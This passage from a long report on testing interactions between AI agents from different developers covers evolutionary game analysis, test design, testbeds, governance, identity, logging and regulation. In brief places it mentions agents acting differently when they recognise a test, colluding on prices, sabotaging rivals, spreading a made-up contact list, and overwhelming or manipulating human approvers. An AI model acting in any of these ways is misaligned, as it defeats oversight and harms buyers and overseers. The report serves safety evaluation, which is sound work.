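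Suppose everyone in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat and earns 30. A newcomer plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds but always defects in the tenth, much as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's tournament. It earns 32 against a tit-for-tat agent, which earns 27, and two newcomers earn 28 each. The newcomer therefore earns more than tit-for-tat whether it is rare (32 against 30) or common (28 against 27), so it replaces tit-for-tat completely and the average payoff falls from 30 to 28. A tester who had only the self-play scores, 30 and 28, would expect users to stay with tit-for-tat.

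Tewolde and colleagues applied this analysis to six models and found that a model's rank can depend on the mix of models it plays against. In a public goods game with contracts, a small Qwen model ranked second best when all six models were equally common. After 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, it ranked second worst because the models it had done well against had become rare.

The analysis also showed that competition between agents helps when games are repeated. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs in repeated games rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as the population adapted. Without repetition or another supporting rule, they fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pair.

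*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used the same method to examine whether deceptive strategies would displace cooperative ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) used it to study how well a population resists hostile newcomers with and without communication.

The method assumes that each strategy stays the same while its share changes, which may not hold for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same factor. In replicator dynamics, this affects only how fast the shares change. But the models' apparent use of constant defection changed in the opposite direction from what a related evolutionary model predicted. A matrix built from games with small stakes may therefore not apply to games with large stakes.

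### Choosing which runs to do

Five factors with four settings each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testers can skip most of these by using a covering design, a smaller set of runs that includes every combination of settings for each pair of factors. For example, with three factors and two settings each, four of the eight possible runs are enough to cover every pair.

| Run | Sellers' models | Private channel | Duration |
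|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | No | Short |
| 2 | Same | Yes | Long |
| 3 | Different | No | Long |
| 4 | Different | Yes | Short |

Any two of the factors appear in all four combinations of their settings. For five factors with four settings each, 16 well-chosen runs can cover every combination of settings for every pair of factors. There are ten pairs with 16 combinations each, or 160 in total. Each run covers ten of these combinations, one for each pair, so 16 runs are just enough if no combination is repeated.

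Using fewer runs this way can miss outcomes that depend on three conditions together. None of the four runs in the table gives sellers on different models both a private channel and a long time to use it, so testers would miss a cartel that forms only under those three conditions. The 16 runs in the larger design cover only 160 of the 640 three-way combinations. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 runs, because any three factors have 64 (4³) combinations.

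Each setting also needs repeated runs, because agents behave partly at random. If a setting leads to failure in 20% of runs, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five. Testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 224 runs for 16 settings.

Agents can pass every test run and still fail in use. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, so 300 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, a service that handles a million negotiations a day would have about 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

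A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in one setting. Suppose testers do 20 runs in each of 16 settings and see no failures. The average failure rate is then probably below 1%, but the rate in any single setting could still be as high as 14%. The runs must also be independent. Thousands of trades in one simulated market may amount to a single run if they all follow from the same opening price.

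### Searching for bad outcomes

Covering designs spread runs evenly, so they can miss the worst outcomes if those require a rare combination of conditions. Testers can look for such combinations with an adaptive search, in which they use each result to choose the next run. They pick a measure of harm, such as how much buyers lose, and start with a small covering design. They then take the settings that caused the most harm, change one or two conditions in each, keep the changes that increase the harm, and repeat.

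Testers can search over partners as well as settings. Leibo and colleagues trained their background agents by trial and reward, and a tester could do the same but reward the agents for the damage they cause. Language models could probably do some of the searching. In the experiment by Chirra and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to check how robust its own programs were.

Such a search tends to overstate the failure rates of the worst settings it finds. Suppose testers run each of 100 settings 20 times, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. There is still an 80% chance that at least one setting will fail in four or more of its 20 runs, an apparent failure rate of at least 20%. Testers should therefore rerun the worst settings before reporting them. A confirmed failure shows only that the agents can fail in that setting. Estimating how often they fail in practice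 requires testing them in a sample of the conditions in which people use them.

### Separating the effect of interaction

A failure that occurs in a group of agents may have nothing to do with their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure, and the same distinctions apply to other failures. Testing for each role requires a different comparison.

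| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited: the failure is about as common without interaction | An agent misreads a contract as often alone as in a team | The same task with one agent |
| Amplified: interaction makes the failure more likely or more harmful | Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% | The same task without the interaction |
| Composition-induced: the failure appears only in combination | Two code changes pass their own tests but fail together | Each part alone, then both together |
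| Structurally multi-agent: the failure can't exist with one agent | Sellers fix a price | The same group with one relation changed, such as a closed private channel |

Price fixing needs a different comparison because a single seller can't form a cartel. Testers have to keep several sellers and vary how those sellers can coordinate.

Most studies show that an attack worked on a group of agents but not how much the group contributed, because they lack the right comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations, some of which tested more than one kind of failure. Of the 21 that studied inherited or amplified failures, only six ran a single agent for comparison. Of the 36 that studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, 12 changed the relation in question.

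Testers can run each agent alone, then with copies of itself, and then with agents from other developers. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of interaction, and comparing the last two shows the effect of combining different agents. A study that compares only a single agent with a mixture can't separate these effects.

Testers can check whether one agent's message caused another to raise its price by rerunning the interaction from that point without the message, much as Fish and colleagues did when they replaced pricing agents' notes. Even complete logs can show only that the price rose after the message, not whether it would have risen anyway.

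### Testing abilities and tendencies

More rounds of the prisoner's dilemma may add little, because an agent's choice can depend on how the game is worded or on the agent's familiarity with it. An agent may also cooperate only because it failed to work out that defecting would score higher. Such an agent would look safe until its developer improved its reasoning.

Evaluators could instead test separately the abilities and tendencies that contribute to cooperation. Tests of ability would check whether the agent can predict how a partner will respond, or find a deal that is better for both sides. Tests of tendency would check whether it keeps a promise when doing so has come to be against its interests, makes threats, or gives up some of its own gains to stop another agent from getting ahead.

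Testers would measure one such property with many short tasks that differ in wording and setting. They would then change the property, through prompts or training, and check in a full simulation whether the outcome changes. They would use the results to predict what an untested mixture of agents will do, then run that mixture to check. Testers would still use games and simulations, but to test predictions.

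Testing recall and application separately can reveal gaps that don't show up in a game score. Chirra and colleagues asked models about conventions that people use to give hints in Hanabi. The models earned 83 to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions but got only 42 to 75% of the worked examples right. An agent could therefore describe a market's customs correctly and still break them.

There is some evidence that individual abilities affect results in groups. Smith and colleagues estimated the abilities behind each Concordia agent's scores and found that persuasion was the main one that set the best agents apart from the baseline. But prompts that improved agents' play in Kumar and colleagues' games did little to improve the agents' research reports, and a tendency may appear only around certain other agents, as when one agent copies another's cheating. Testing agents separately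 can therefore narrow down which mixtures to test, but the mixtures still need to be tested.

### What recent testbeds cover

Four testbeds make models from several developers compete. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games in which seven players talk in private, vote one another out and finally elect a winner. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), players trade resources, turn them into more valuable ones and bid for assets. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten strategy board games. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), models compete for simulated users.

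| Testbed | What it varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Island | 49 models, with new opponents in each game | Total welfare, copies of one model in the same game, high stakes |
| SidConArena | Models and starting positions | Harm to outsiders, and more than 20 mixed games |
| Eurogame arena | Nine models, four scaffolds and ten games | Messages and negotiation |
| Simulated marketplace | Seven models and when a new one enters | Any dealings between the models |

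These testbeds mainly measure which model does best, not how well the group does. Suppose three trading agents finish one game with 30, 29 and 28 points. In the next game, the agent that had 28 sabotages the others and finishes with 12 points, while they finish with 6 and 5. Its rating rises because it moved from last place to first, even though it scored 16 fewer points and the group's total fell from 87 to 23. A developer that trains its agents to climb such a ranking could be training them to sabotage others.

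SidConArena shows the problem most clearly because its trades can benefit both sides. But its Elo rating, a method from chess, is zero-sum, so one model can rise only if others fall. Feng and colleagues also measured how much value groups created when all their agents ran on the same model, and those results didn't fully match the Elo ranking. There were only 20 mixed games, so some of the mismatch could be chance.

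A model's rating can also depend on which other models are playing. Murphy gives each model a skill score and assumes that its chance of winning equals its score divided by the sum of all players' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 5.64, so against six players with a score of 1 it should win 48% of games. But voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer, and OpenAI's models were 15.7 points more likely to. A model's chances therefore depend on who is voting, and Murphy accepts that this is a problem for the scoring. The players had anonymous names, so similar styles of argument may explain the preference better than loyalty.

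The Eurogame results show why testers need to vary scaffolds as well as models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max outranked 70% of its opponents with one scaffold and 58% with another, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol outranked about 75% with either. Rankings based on nine games correctly predicted the order of 84% of pairs in the tenth. Competitive skill therefore seems to carry over between board games, but none of these games allowed players to negotiate.

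The simulated marketplace shows that success can depend on timing too. Qwen3 had the best score on a fact-answering test, and it would have had 29% of the market if share were proportional to score. When it entered halfway through, it got 36% of the remaining questions. In another simulation, where it competed from the start and a different model entered late, it got 58% of the questions over the same period. There were only ten simulated users, and the two markets differed in other ways. Still, replicator dynamics leaves out the habits that users form, so it may incorrectly predict how fast a better agent would spread.

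### Can testers trust the results?

Agents may recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. The best way to address this is to build tests from records of real transactions, run recognisable and disguised versions, and compare how the agents behave in each. Short tasks that test one tendency at a time are easier to disguise than an invented town or a game show.

Testers can also check whether a model is already familiar with the test. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, yet its programs beat every earlier method in Chirra and colleagues' comparison. The models also did well on two new layouts. These results make it unlikely that the models relied on memorised solutions, but they don't show whether the models suspected they were being tested.

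Another objection is that results from toy games and simulated towns such as Emergence World may not transfer to real work. This is a strong objection to using a game to certify that an agent is safe, but a weaker one when testers use games to find a mechanism, such as the effect of a private channel on prices, and then look for the same mechanism in a realistic market. Even if a game fails to predict the realistic result, running it takes few resources.

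Models also change before results come out. By the time Tewolde and colleagues presented their results at a conference in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the study. The best response is to automate the tests and rerun them with each release. This takes less work than it may seem, because ten models form 55 pairs, including each model with itself, and an eleventh adds only 11 more. Testers can update part of the background population and keep the rest unchanged so that results stay comparable over time. Findings about rules, such as whether contracts help, may last longer than rankings of models.

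### Which parts of the range remain untested

Published experiments cover the simplest conditions well but have the largest gaps where agents with different owners can respond to one another. Attack studies have the same gap. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, no agent could join or leave during a run, and in the other two a single administrator controlled all the agents.

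| Part of the range | Well tested | Thinly tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pairs in simple games | Mixed groups of three or more | An update to one developer's model during a run |
| Scaffolds | Single agents with different tools | One model with several scaffolds in a mixed group | Owners changing scaffolds in response to one another |
| Goals | Teams with a shared goal | Conflicting instructions to copies of one model | Conflicting instructions to different developers' agents that can all respond |
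| Communication | Public prices and open discussion | Private channels between copies of one model | Private channels between sellers on different developers' models |
| Population | Two to ten agents | More than 100 agents, mostly on one model | Large mixed populations that agents can join and leave |
| Duration | Up to a few hundred rounds | Days or weeks | Months of dealings between the same owners' agents |
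| Hostile agents | Attacks on groups with fixed members | Attacks that spread through a live network | Attacks that spread between different developers' agents on a live network |
| Measures | Task success, winners and cooperation rates | Distribution and harm to third parties | Recovery time in mixed populations |

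## Who has the access, the authority and the duty to test interactions

Testing how different owners' agents respond to one another requires access that few testers have. A company normally can't test its own agent in a laboratory with a rival's agent set up as the rival's customers use it. In August 2026, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, completed a framework for the Australian government that helps explain who could run such tests. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

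Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations follow shared rules, either agreed among the organisations or set by a platform. Open environments have no common authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

### One purchase in three settings

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent buys server hardware from a supplier's agent in an online marketplace. The company gives its agent a spending limit of $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, someone at the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit.

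Suppose the buyer and the supplier were two divisions of one company. The company could read both agents' logs, find the missing check, stop both agents and cancel the order. It could also recreate the exchange in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from real systems, and lower the limit halfway through to see whether the buying agent detects the change.

Full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. Agents can act faster than people can review, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

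One organisation can also govern agents that run on different developers' models. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents running on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Sage could see everything and stop any agent, but each agent still lost more than eight hours to the mistake.

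In the server purchase, each company can see only its own agent's instructions, reasoning and permissions. The marketplace operator can see the offers and the final deal, which looks like any other sale, and can suspend either agent. Once the supplier has shipped the servers, the buyer can't undo the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before deals become final would give the buyer time to catch the mistake.

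On the open internet, the buyer's agent might find the supplier through a public directory. The buyer may not know who owns the other agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. The buyer can log its own side of the interaction and switch off its own agent, but nobody can suspend both agents or order a joint test. The supplier's good reputation may also be fake, because one agent can register many identities that vouch for one another (a Sybil attack).

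| | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the whole exchange | The organisation | Nobody, unless the rules require both sides to share their logs | Nobody |
| Who can stop it | The organisation | Each owner can stop its own agent, and the operator can suspend both | Each owner can stop only its own agent |
| Who can test it | The organisation | The participants together | Each owner, using stand-ins for the other side |

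A company can change tiers without realising it. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company no longer governs every agent in the conversation. It can ask agents to identify themselves but can't force them to, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests that websites use to tell people from software.

The framework draws on published research and conversations with selected companies, and it doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs. It also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so its main analysis doesn't cover a sale between two private individuals' agents, like the bicycle sale at the start of this report.

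### What nobody can test alone

Under shared rules, the main problem is what Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap. No participant can test the complete system, because it includes agents they can't inspect or copy. A company can build stand-ins, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but these may behave very differently from the agents they replace, as the Werewolf results showed.

The shared rules can close this gap by providing for a sandbox and requiring participants to test their agents together in it. They can also require participants to pool monitoring data. Without pooled data, each seller might see only its own agent raising prices, with nobody seeing that all the sellers' prices are rising together.

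Even if the participants agreed to all this, companies that sell agent software may still adopt incompatible standards, so agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools might not be able to use the same identity system. There is also no established way to run a permanent test arena where independent organisations enter their own agents, let them interact for long periods and share the results. The Concordia contest came close, but all its agents ran on one model.

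In open environments, nobody can certify every unfamiliar agent that one's own agent might meet. A single example shows that an agent can do something, but failing to find one doesn't show that it can't, especially if its owner has a reason to hide the ability. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether one's own agent can withstand a capable and hostile partner.

Test results can also become outdated when the environment changes. A booking agent may pass its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, then six months later compete with dozens for scarce reservations. Reid and colleagues suggest updating the simulations regularly and checking whether the agent's behaviour has drifted from an earlier baseline. The baseline check can detect changes in the agent, but an unchanged agent may still do badly in the new market.

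Several other problems in open environments need many organisations to act together:

- **Identity.** No widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents.
- **Reputation.** No working system both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to pass on praise more than criticism.
- **Emergency stops.** If a harmful instruction spreads through several marketplaces and tool directories, their operators have no established way to pause them together. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted its customers' business.
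- **Monitoring.** Nobody can see enough of the population to notice a group of agents gaining unusual power.
- **Readability.** Agents may develop shorthand that people can't follow.

The less testers know about where an agent will work, the more they have to measure what it can do instead of what it tends to do. This limitation is serious because an agent's tendencies can depend on the agents it interacts with.

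### What a tester needs

A joint test depends on information that different organisations hold.

| What the tester needs | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Running the agents together | Each model's developer |
| Version notices | Knowing when a result may be out of date | The developer, and the deployer if it chooses when to update |
| Scaffolds | Testing the agent that others will actually meet | The deployer |
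| Interaction logs | Finding causes and building realistic tests | Each deployer has its own side, and a platform may have the messages |
| Incident reports | Knowing which failures to look for | Usually the deployer that discovered the failure |
| Agent identities | Telling which agents, owners and versions took part | The deployer, the platform or an identity service |

Models are often the easiest to access because developers sell access or release them openly, which is how researchers could run most of the cross-developer experiments in this report. Scaffolds are harder to get because they contain a company's prompts and business rules, but without them a tester may be studying a different agent from the one in use.

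A deployer can take part in a test without handing over its scaffold by running its agent in a shared sandbox, where the tester sees the agent's messages and actions but not its code. This is enough to measure outcomes. To find out why an outcome occurred, the tester may still need to change the prompts or memory and rerun the test.

Version notices matter because the mix of interacting models changes often. With eight model releases a year at random times, a six-week joint test has about a 60% chance of overlapping with at least one release. With advance notice, testers could schedule around a release or include the new model.

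Incident reports are scarce and unrepresentative. Public databases mostly contain failures that had already become public, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database. Reid and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the subtler failures they discover internally. A tester who relied on public reports would therefore look for dramatic accidents and could miss everyday failures.

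### How identifiers and shared logs would work

If the server supplier wants other companies' agents to recognise its sales agent, it can create a pair of linked codes called keys. The agent signs its messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes publishing the public key under a decentralised identifier, a permanent name that leads to a small file containing the agent's public keys and contact details. No central authority controls the identifier, so the agent can use it on any platform.

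An identifier shows only that the same key signed several messages. To establish a track record, the supplier's agent needs credentials, such as a marketplace's signed statement that the agent has completed 500 sales. The agent shows this statement to the buyer's agent, which checks the marketplace's signature. The buyer still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

Holding anyone responsible also requires a link between the identifier and a legal owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second Google DeepMind paper, proposes requiring this link before an agent can enter a market, including for agents that other agents create. Moltbook had no such link, and security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind its more than 1.5 million registered agents, as Reid and colleagues report. Identifiers used for testing would also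 have to distinguish between agents with the same owner, ideally with a record of each agent's model and scaffold versions.

Identities are harder to withdraw than to issue. If a thief copies a supplier's private key, nobody can reliably warn everyone who might accept it. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

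A shared log would combine both sides' records of a deal. Reid and colleagues propose that each company record its own agents' actions and sign that part of the log. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds a way to detect later changes to the records. Each record *r*ₙ gets a fingerprint *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *H* is a public formula that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one character of the text produces a completely different code.

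Suppose record 3 says the supplier offered the servers for $14,000. If the supplier later changes the figure to $15,000, *h*₃ no longer matches the record. Correcting *h*₃ would change *h*₄ and every later fingerprint. The buyer can detect the change if it kept a copy of the latest fingerprint. If nobody outside the supplier has a copy, the supplier can recalculate the whole chain without being detected.

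The fingerprints can't show whether a record was true or complete when it was made. In the server purchase, a log of the messages between the two agents would show an ordinary sale. The mistake is visible only if the buyer's part of the log also includes when its agent checked the spending limit and when the company lowered it.

### The cost to privacy and to small deployers

The buyer has good reason to keep those records from the supplier, because a supplier that knows the buyer can spend $20,000 has little reason to offer $14,000. Shared logs could also help competitors coordinate, as US prosecutors feared when landlords pooled rental data. Detailed logs should therefore go to an independent tester rather than to the other participants.

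Agents can reveal less by using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The buyer's agent could prove it can afford $14,000 without showing its limit. Companies can also share patterns instead of records. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection together without sharing customer data, according to Reid and colleagues.

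Privacy can conflict with testing even when the cryptography works. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a fresh proof for each interaction so that observers can't link one agent's activities over time. This would also stop a tester from following a seller's agent through the hundreds of sales needed to detect price fixing. A person or organisation would need the power to link the records again, and participants would have to trust them not to abuse it.

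Small deployers would pay more per deal for safeguards that cost every company the same amount. If identity checks, secure logs and audits cost each company $50,000 a year, that would add 50 cents per deal for a company whose agents make 100,000 deals a year, but $50 per deal for one whose agents make 1,000. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends adjusting disclosure requirements to a company's size. But a small company's agent can still cause serious harm, so the volume and value of its deals may be a better basis for setting those requirements than its number of employees.

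Registration could also exclude people who run their own agents. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but someone who runs open-source software at home has no one to issue them. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of outlawing transactions with unregistered agents. Unless registration were cheap and open to everyone, such a law could force small deployers to use the large platforms.

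### No current rule requires a joint test

The EU AI Act imposes the most relevant legal duties, but they apply to models rather than to interactions between agents. Article 55 requires the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require tests with agents that run on another developer's model. The developers who bear these duties also often have no control over the scaffolds that deployers build.

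The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. A developer that follows the Code therefore has a reason to consider interaction, but the Code doesn't call for testing its agents with a rival's. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the "small number" of companies that provide the most advanced models.

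The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission, which can include requests for information and for access to models. The Commission could in principle use these powers to obtain models from several developers, but it would still lack the deployers' scaffolds and logs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, but it isn't a regulator. Companies follow its standards voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding, so this work doesn't create a duty to test interactions.

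The three main federal proposals on frontier AI had not become law by early December 2026, so they don't create a duty to test interactions. All three would set up evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators in one company would still need access to another company's agents to test how the two companies' agents interact.

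The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries, warns governments about the risks of interactions between agents but cannot require anyone to test for them. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, the report finds that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

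At present, an obligation to test agents together would have to come from a contract. A marketplace can make joint tests a condition of entry, and a large buyer can demand them from its suppliers, but neither can bind companies that don't sign a contract with it.

### Designed markets

Both Google DeepMind papers propose building markets specifically for agents, with safety rules from the start. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls these sandbox economies. A key feature of each is its permeability, which is how much it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. According to the paper, a highly permeable agent economy is likely to develop by accident unless people intervene. No single company can prevent this, because other companies' agents would keep trading in the ordinary economy.

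In the kind of market that *Distributional AGI Safety* describes, the server supplier's agent would have to pass safety tests, register under an identity tied to the supplier, and deposit a bond that it would lose if it cheated. Software would release the payment only after checking the result against the contract, with another AI system as judge if the check required interpretation. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity became abnormal.

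Such a market would give testers much of what they now lack, because its operator could observe every exchange, stop any agent and repeat a situation with one condition changed. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small pilots supervised by regulators, in which agents might manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. These pilots could produce the first good evidence of how agents with different owners behave over months of real work.

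An agent market can't be both sealed and useful, because goods such as servers eventually have to be delivered, and every connection to the outside world is a route by which harm can escape. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose human approval for consequential actions, but accept that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who give it.

The paper proposes several layers of defence, which work well only if they fail independently. If each of four layers misses 10% of harmful deals, one harmful deal in 10,000 gets past all four when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same deals. Shared failures become more likely if AI systems with similar weaknesses act as traders, overseers and judges. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, which found that when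 two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Central control also creates a valuable target, because whoever takes over the identity registry or the circuit breakers could shut out rivals or disable the safeguards. *Distributional AGI Safety* does not solve this problem. The paper mainly concerns a future network whose agents together reach general intelligence, and many of the measures it proposes don't exist yet. Some, such as identities tied to owners and tamper-evident logs, would be useful even if that network never develops.

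### Regulators and courts

A regulator could compel companies to cooperate, whereas a market operator can't compel those that stay out of its market. It could require developers to announce updates, deployers to report incidents and both to supply agents for joint tests. It could also revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. These powers matter most for companies that benefit from harmful interactions, such as sellers whose agents keep prices high.

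But a regulator would have to choose which of the many possible mixtures of agents to test, and a fixed list would soon go out of date. Its authority would usually stop at the national border, while agents can trade across borders. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that governments set the safety goals and license private auditors and insurers, which would compete to check compliance. This could add expertise and speed, but auditors that depend on companies for business may also compete by being lenient.

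A third approach is to rely on existing liability and contract law. Courts decide who pays after something goes wrong, so nobody has to predict every failure. Companies that expect to pay have a reason to test, and insurers can charge more for agents that haven't passed tests. In the server purchase, the marketplace's terms and dispute process can already settle who bears the cost, so a new testing regime might add little.

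This approach works less well when the victims have no contract with the companies involved, or when no single action caused the harm. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible sources of a harmful action: the model, the scaffold, faulty data, a user's malicious request, an attack by another agent, failed safeguards and the interaction itself. A court needs records from both sides to decide among these, and it has to identify an agent's owner before it can order the owner to pay compensation. Liability law therefore depends on much of the same logging and identity infrastructure as testing.

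The two papers suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one legal entity, as the law does with a company. A victim would then not have to prove which agent was at fault. But a company has assets and a registered address, and a newly formed group of agents with different owners may have neither. The law would still need a rule for dividing the damages among the owners.

Marketplace operators are probably best placed to start joint testing, because they can already set conditions of entry, require logs and suspend agents. For example, they don't need a new law to test a server purchase in which the spending limit changes halfway through. But a marketplace can't require notice of updates from developers that haven't accepted its terms, or apply its rules to deals that agents make elsewhere. Those powers would have to come from legislation or from standards that most developers adopt.

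## What companies gain and lose by testing together

A marketplace operator could start joint tests without a new law, but someone has to pay for them, and the companies have to want the results. Even a joint test that is worth more than it costs may not happen, because each company would rather let the others pay.

### A test that no firm pays for

Suppose ten firms' agents trade with one another. A joint test would cost 5 and save each firm 1 by preventing failed deals. The total saving is 10, so the test is worth doing. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 4, while the other nine would each gain 1 without paying.

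If all ten firms share the cost, each pays 0.5 and gains 0.5. A firm that expects the rest to go ahead without it does better by dropping out, because it gains the full 1 without paying. Each departure raises the cost for those who stay. Six firms would gain only 0.17 each, five would break even, and four would lose 0.25 each.

An organiser can remove the temptation by asking each firm to pledge 0.5 and running the test only if all ten do. No firm can then get the test for free or pay for one that doesn't happen, so pledging never leaves a firm worse off than refusing. But a single firm that dislikes the test for some other reason can stop it. If the organiser requires only six pledges, no single firm can stop the test, but each hopes to be among the four that don't pay.

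The problem is easier to solve when one firm gets most of the savings. If a firm made most of the deals and saved 6, it would pay the full test cost of 5 and still gain 1. In practice, nobody knows the savings before the test, and a firm that wants to pay a smaller share has a reason to understate its estimate.

### Reasons to avoid the results

Even a free test may reveal a failure that the developer can't fix. In the shared-risk game, one Qwen agent made most groups of Gemini agents miss their target, and Google can't retrain Alibaba's model. Google could train Gemini agents to pay extra, as the Grok agents did, but Gemini's users would then pay to make up for a weakness in another company's model.

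The results could also hurt Google's reputation. A reader who saw only those mixed groups' failure rate might blame either company, and a company can avoid that risk by refusing to take part. Deployers have another reason to refuse, because their logs contain customers' data and negotiating limits.

Customers may also prefer an agent that beats other agents to one that cooperates with them. Suppose agents that buy and sell bicycles are either soft or tough, and each sale has $50 of joint gain to divide. Two soft agents split it evenly. A tough agent gets $35 from a soft one, and two tough agents fail to agree. If every agent is soft, each customer gains $25, but anyone who switches to a tough agent gains $35. Customers stop switching once 40% of agents are tough, because both kinds then earn $21 on average. At that point, 16% of attempted sales fail.

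A joint test could reveal this loss, but no developer could recover it alone. If one developer made its agents softer, rivals' tough agents would earn more and take its customers. Customers who lose out may not complain, since people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

### Who loses when deals fail

Some companies lose enough money on failed deals to justify paying for tests themselves. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission on a $275 bicycle loses $27.50 whenever a sale that both sides wanted falls through. If 16% of 100,000 such sales fail in a year, it loses $440,000. A test that helped halve those failures would be worth $220,000 a year to the marketplace alone.

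The same commission gives the operator little reason to look for price-fixing, because the operator earns more from a cartel, at least until buyers go elsewhere. In the earlier example of competing shops, buyers spend 900 in total at the competitive price and 2,475 at the monopoly price, so a 10% commission rises from 90 to 247.50.

Large buyers have the opposite interest, because they pay the higher price. A hospital chain or a government department that buys through agents could demand test results from its suppliers. Insurers would want to know about rare, expensive failures, especially those that could affect many clients at once because their agents run on the same model. But they couldn't charge more for untested agents until they had enough data to estimate the risk.

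Developers lose too if people stop trusting agents with purchases. A customer whose agent fails to close a deal may not know or care which company's model caused the problem, so one developer's failures can reduce demand for every developer's agents.

These sponsors would pay for different tests. None of them has a strong reason to measure harm to outsiders, such as residents disturbed by delivery lorries, so tests for that kind of harm would probably need public money.

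### Amazon and the shopping agents

A marketplace can require a test only from agents it can recognise and keep out. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, shows that a platform may struggle to do either. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops for its users. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

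In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from shopping on Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

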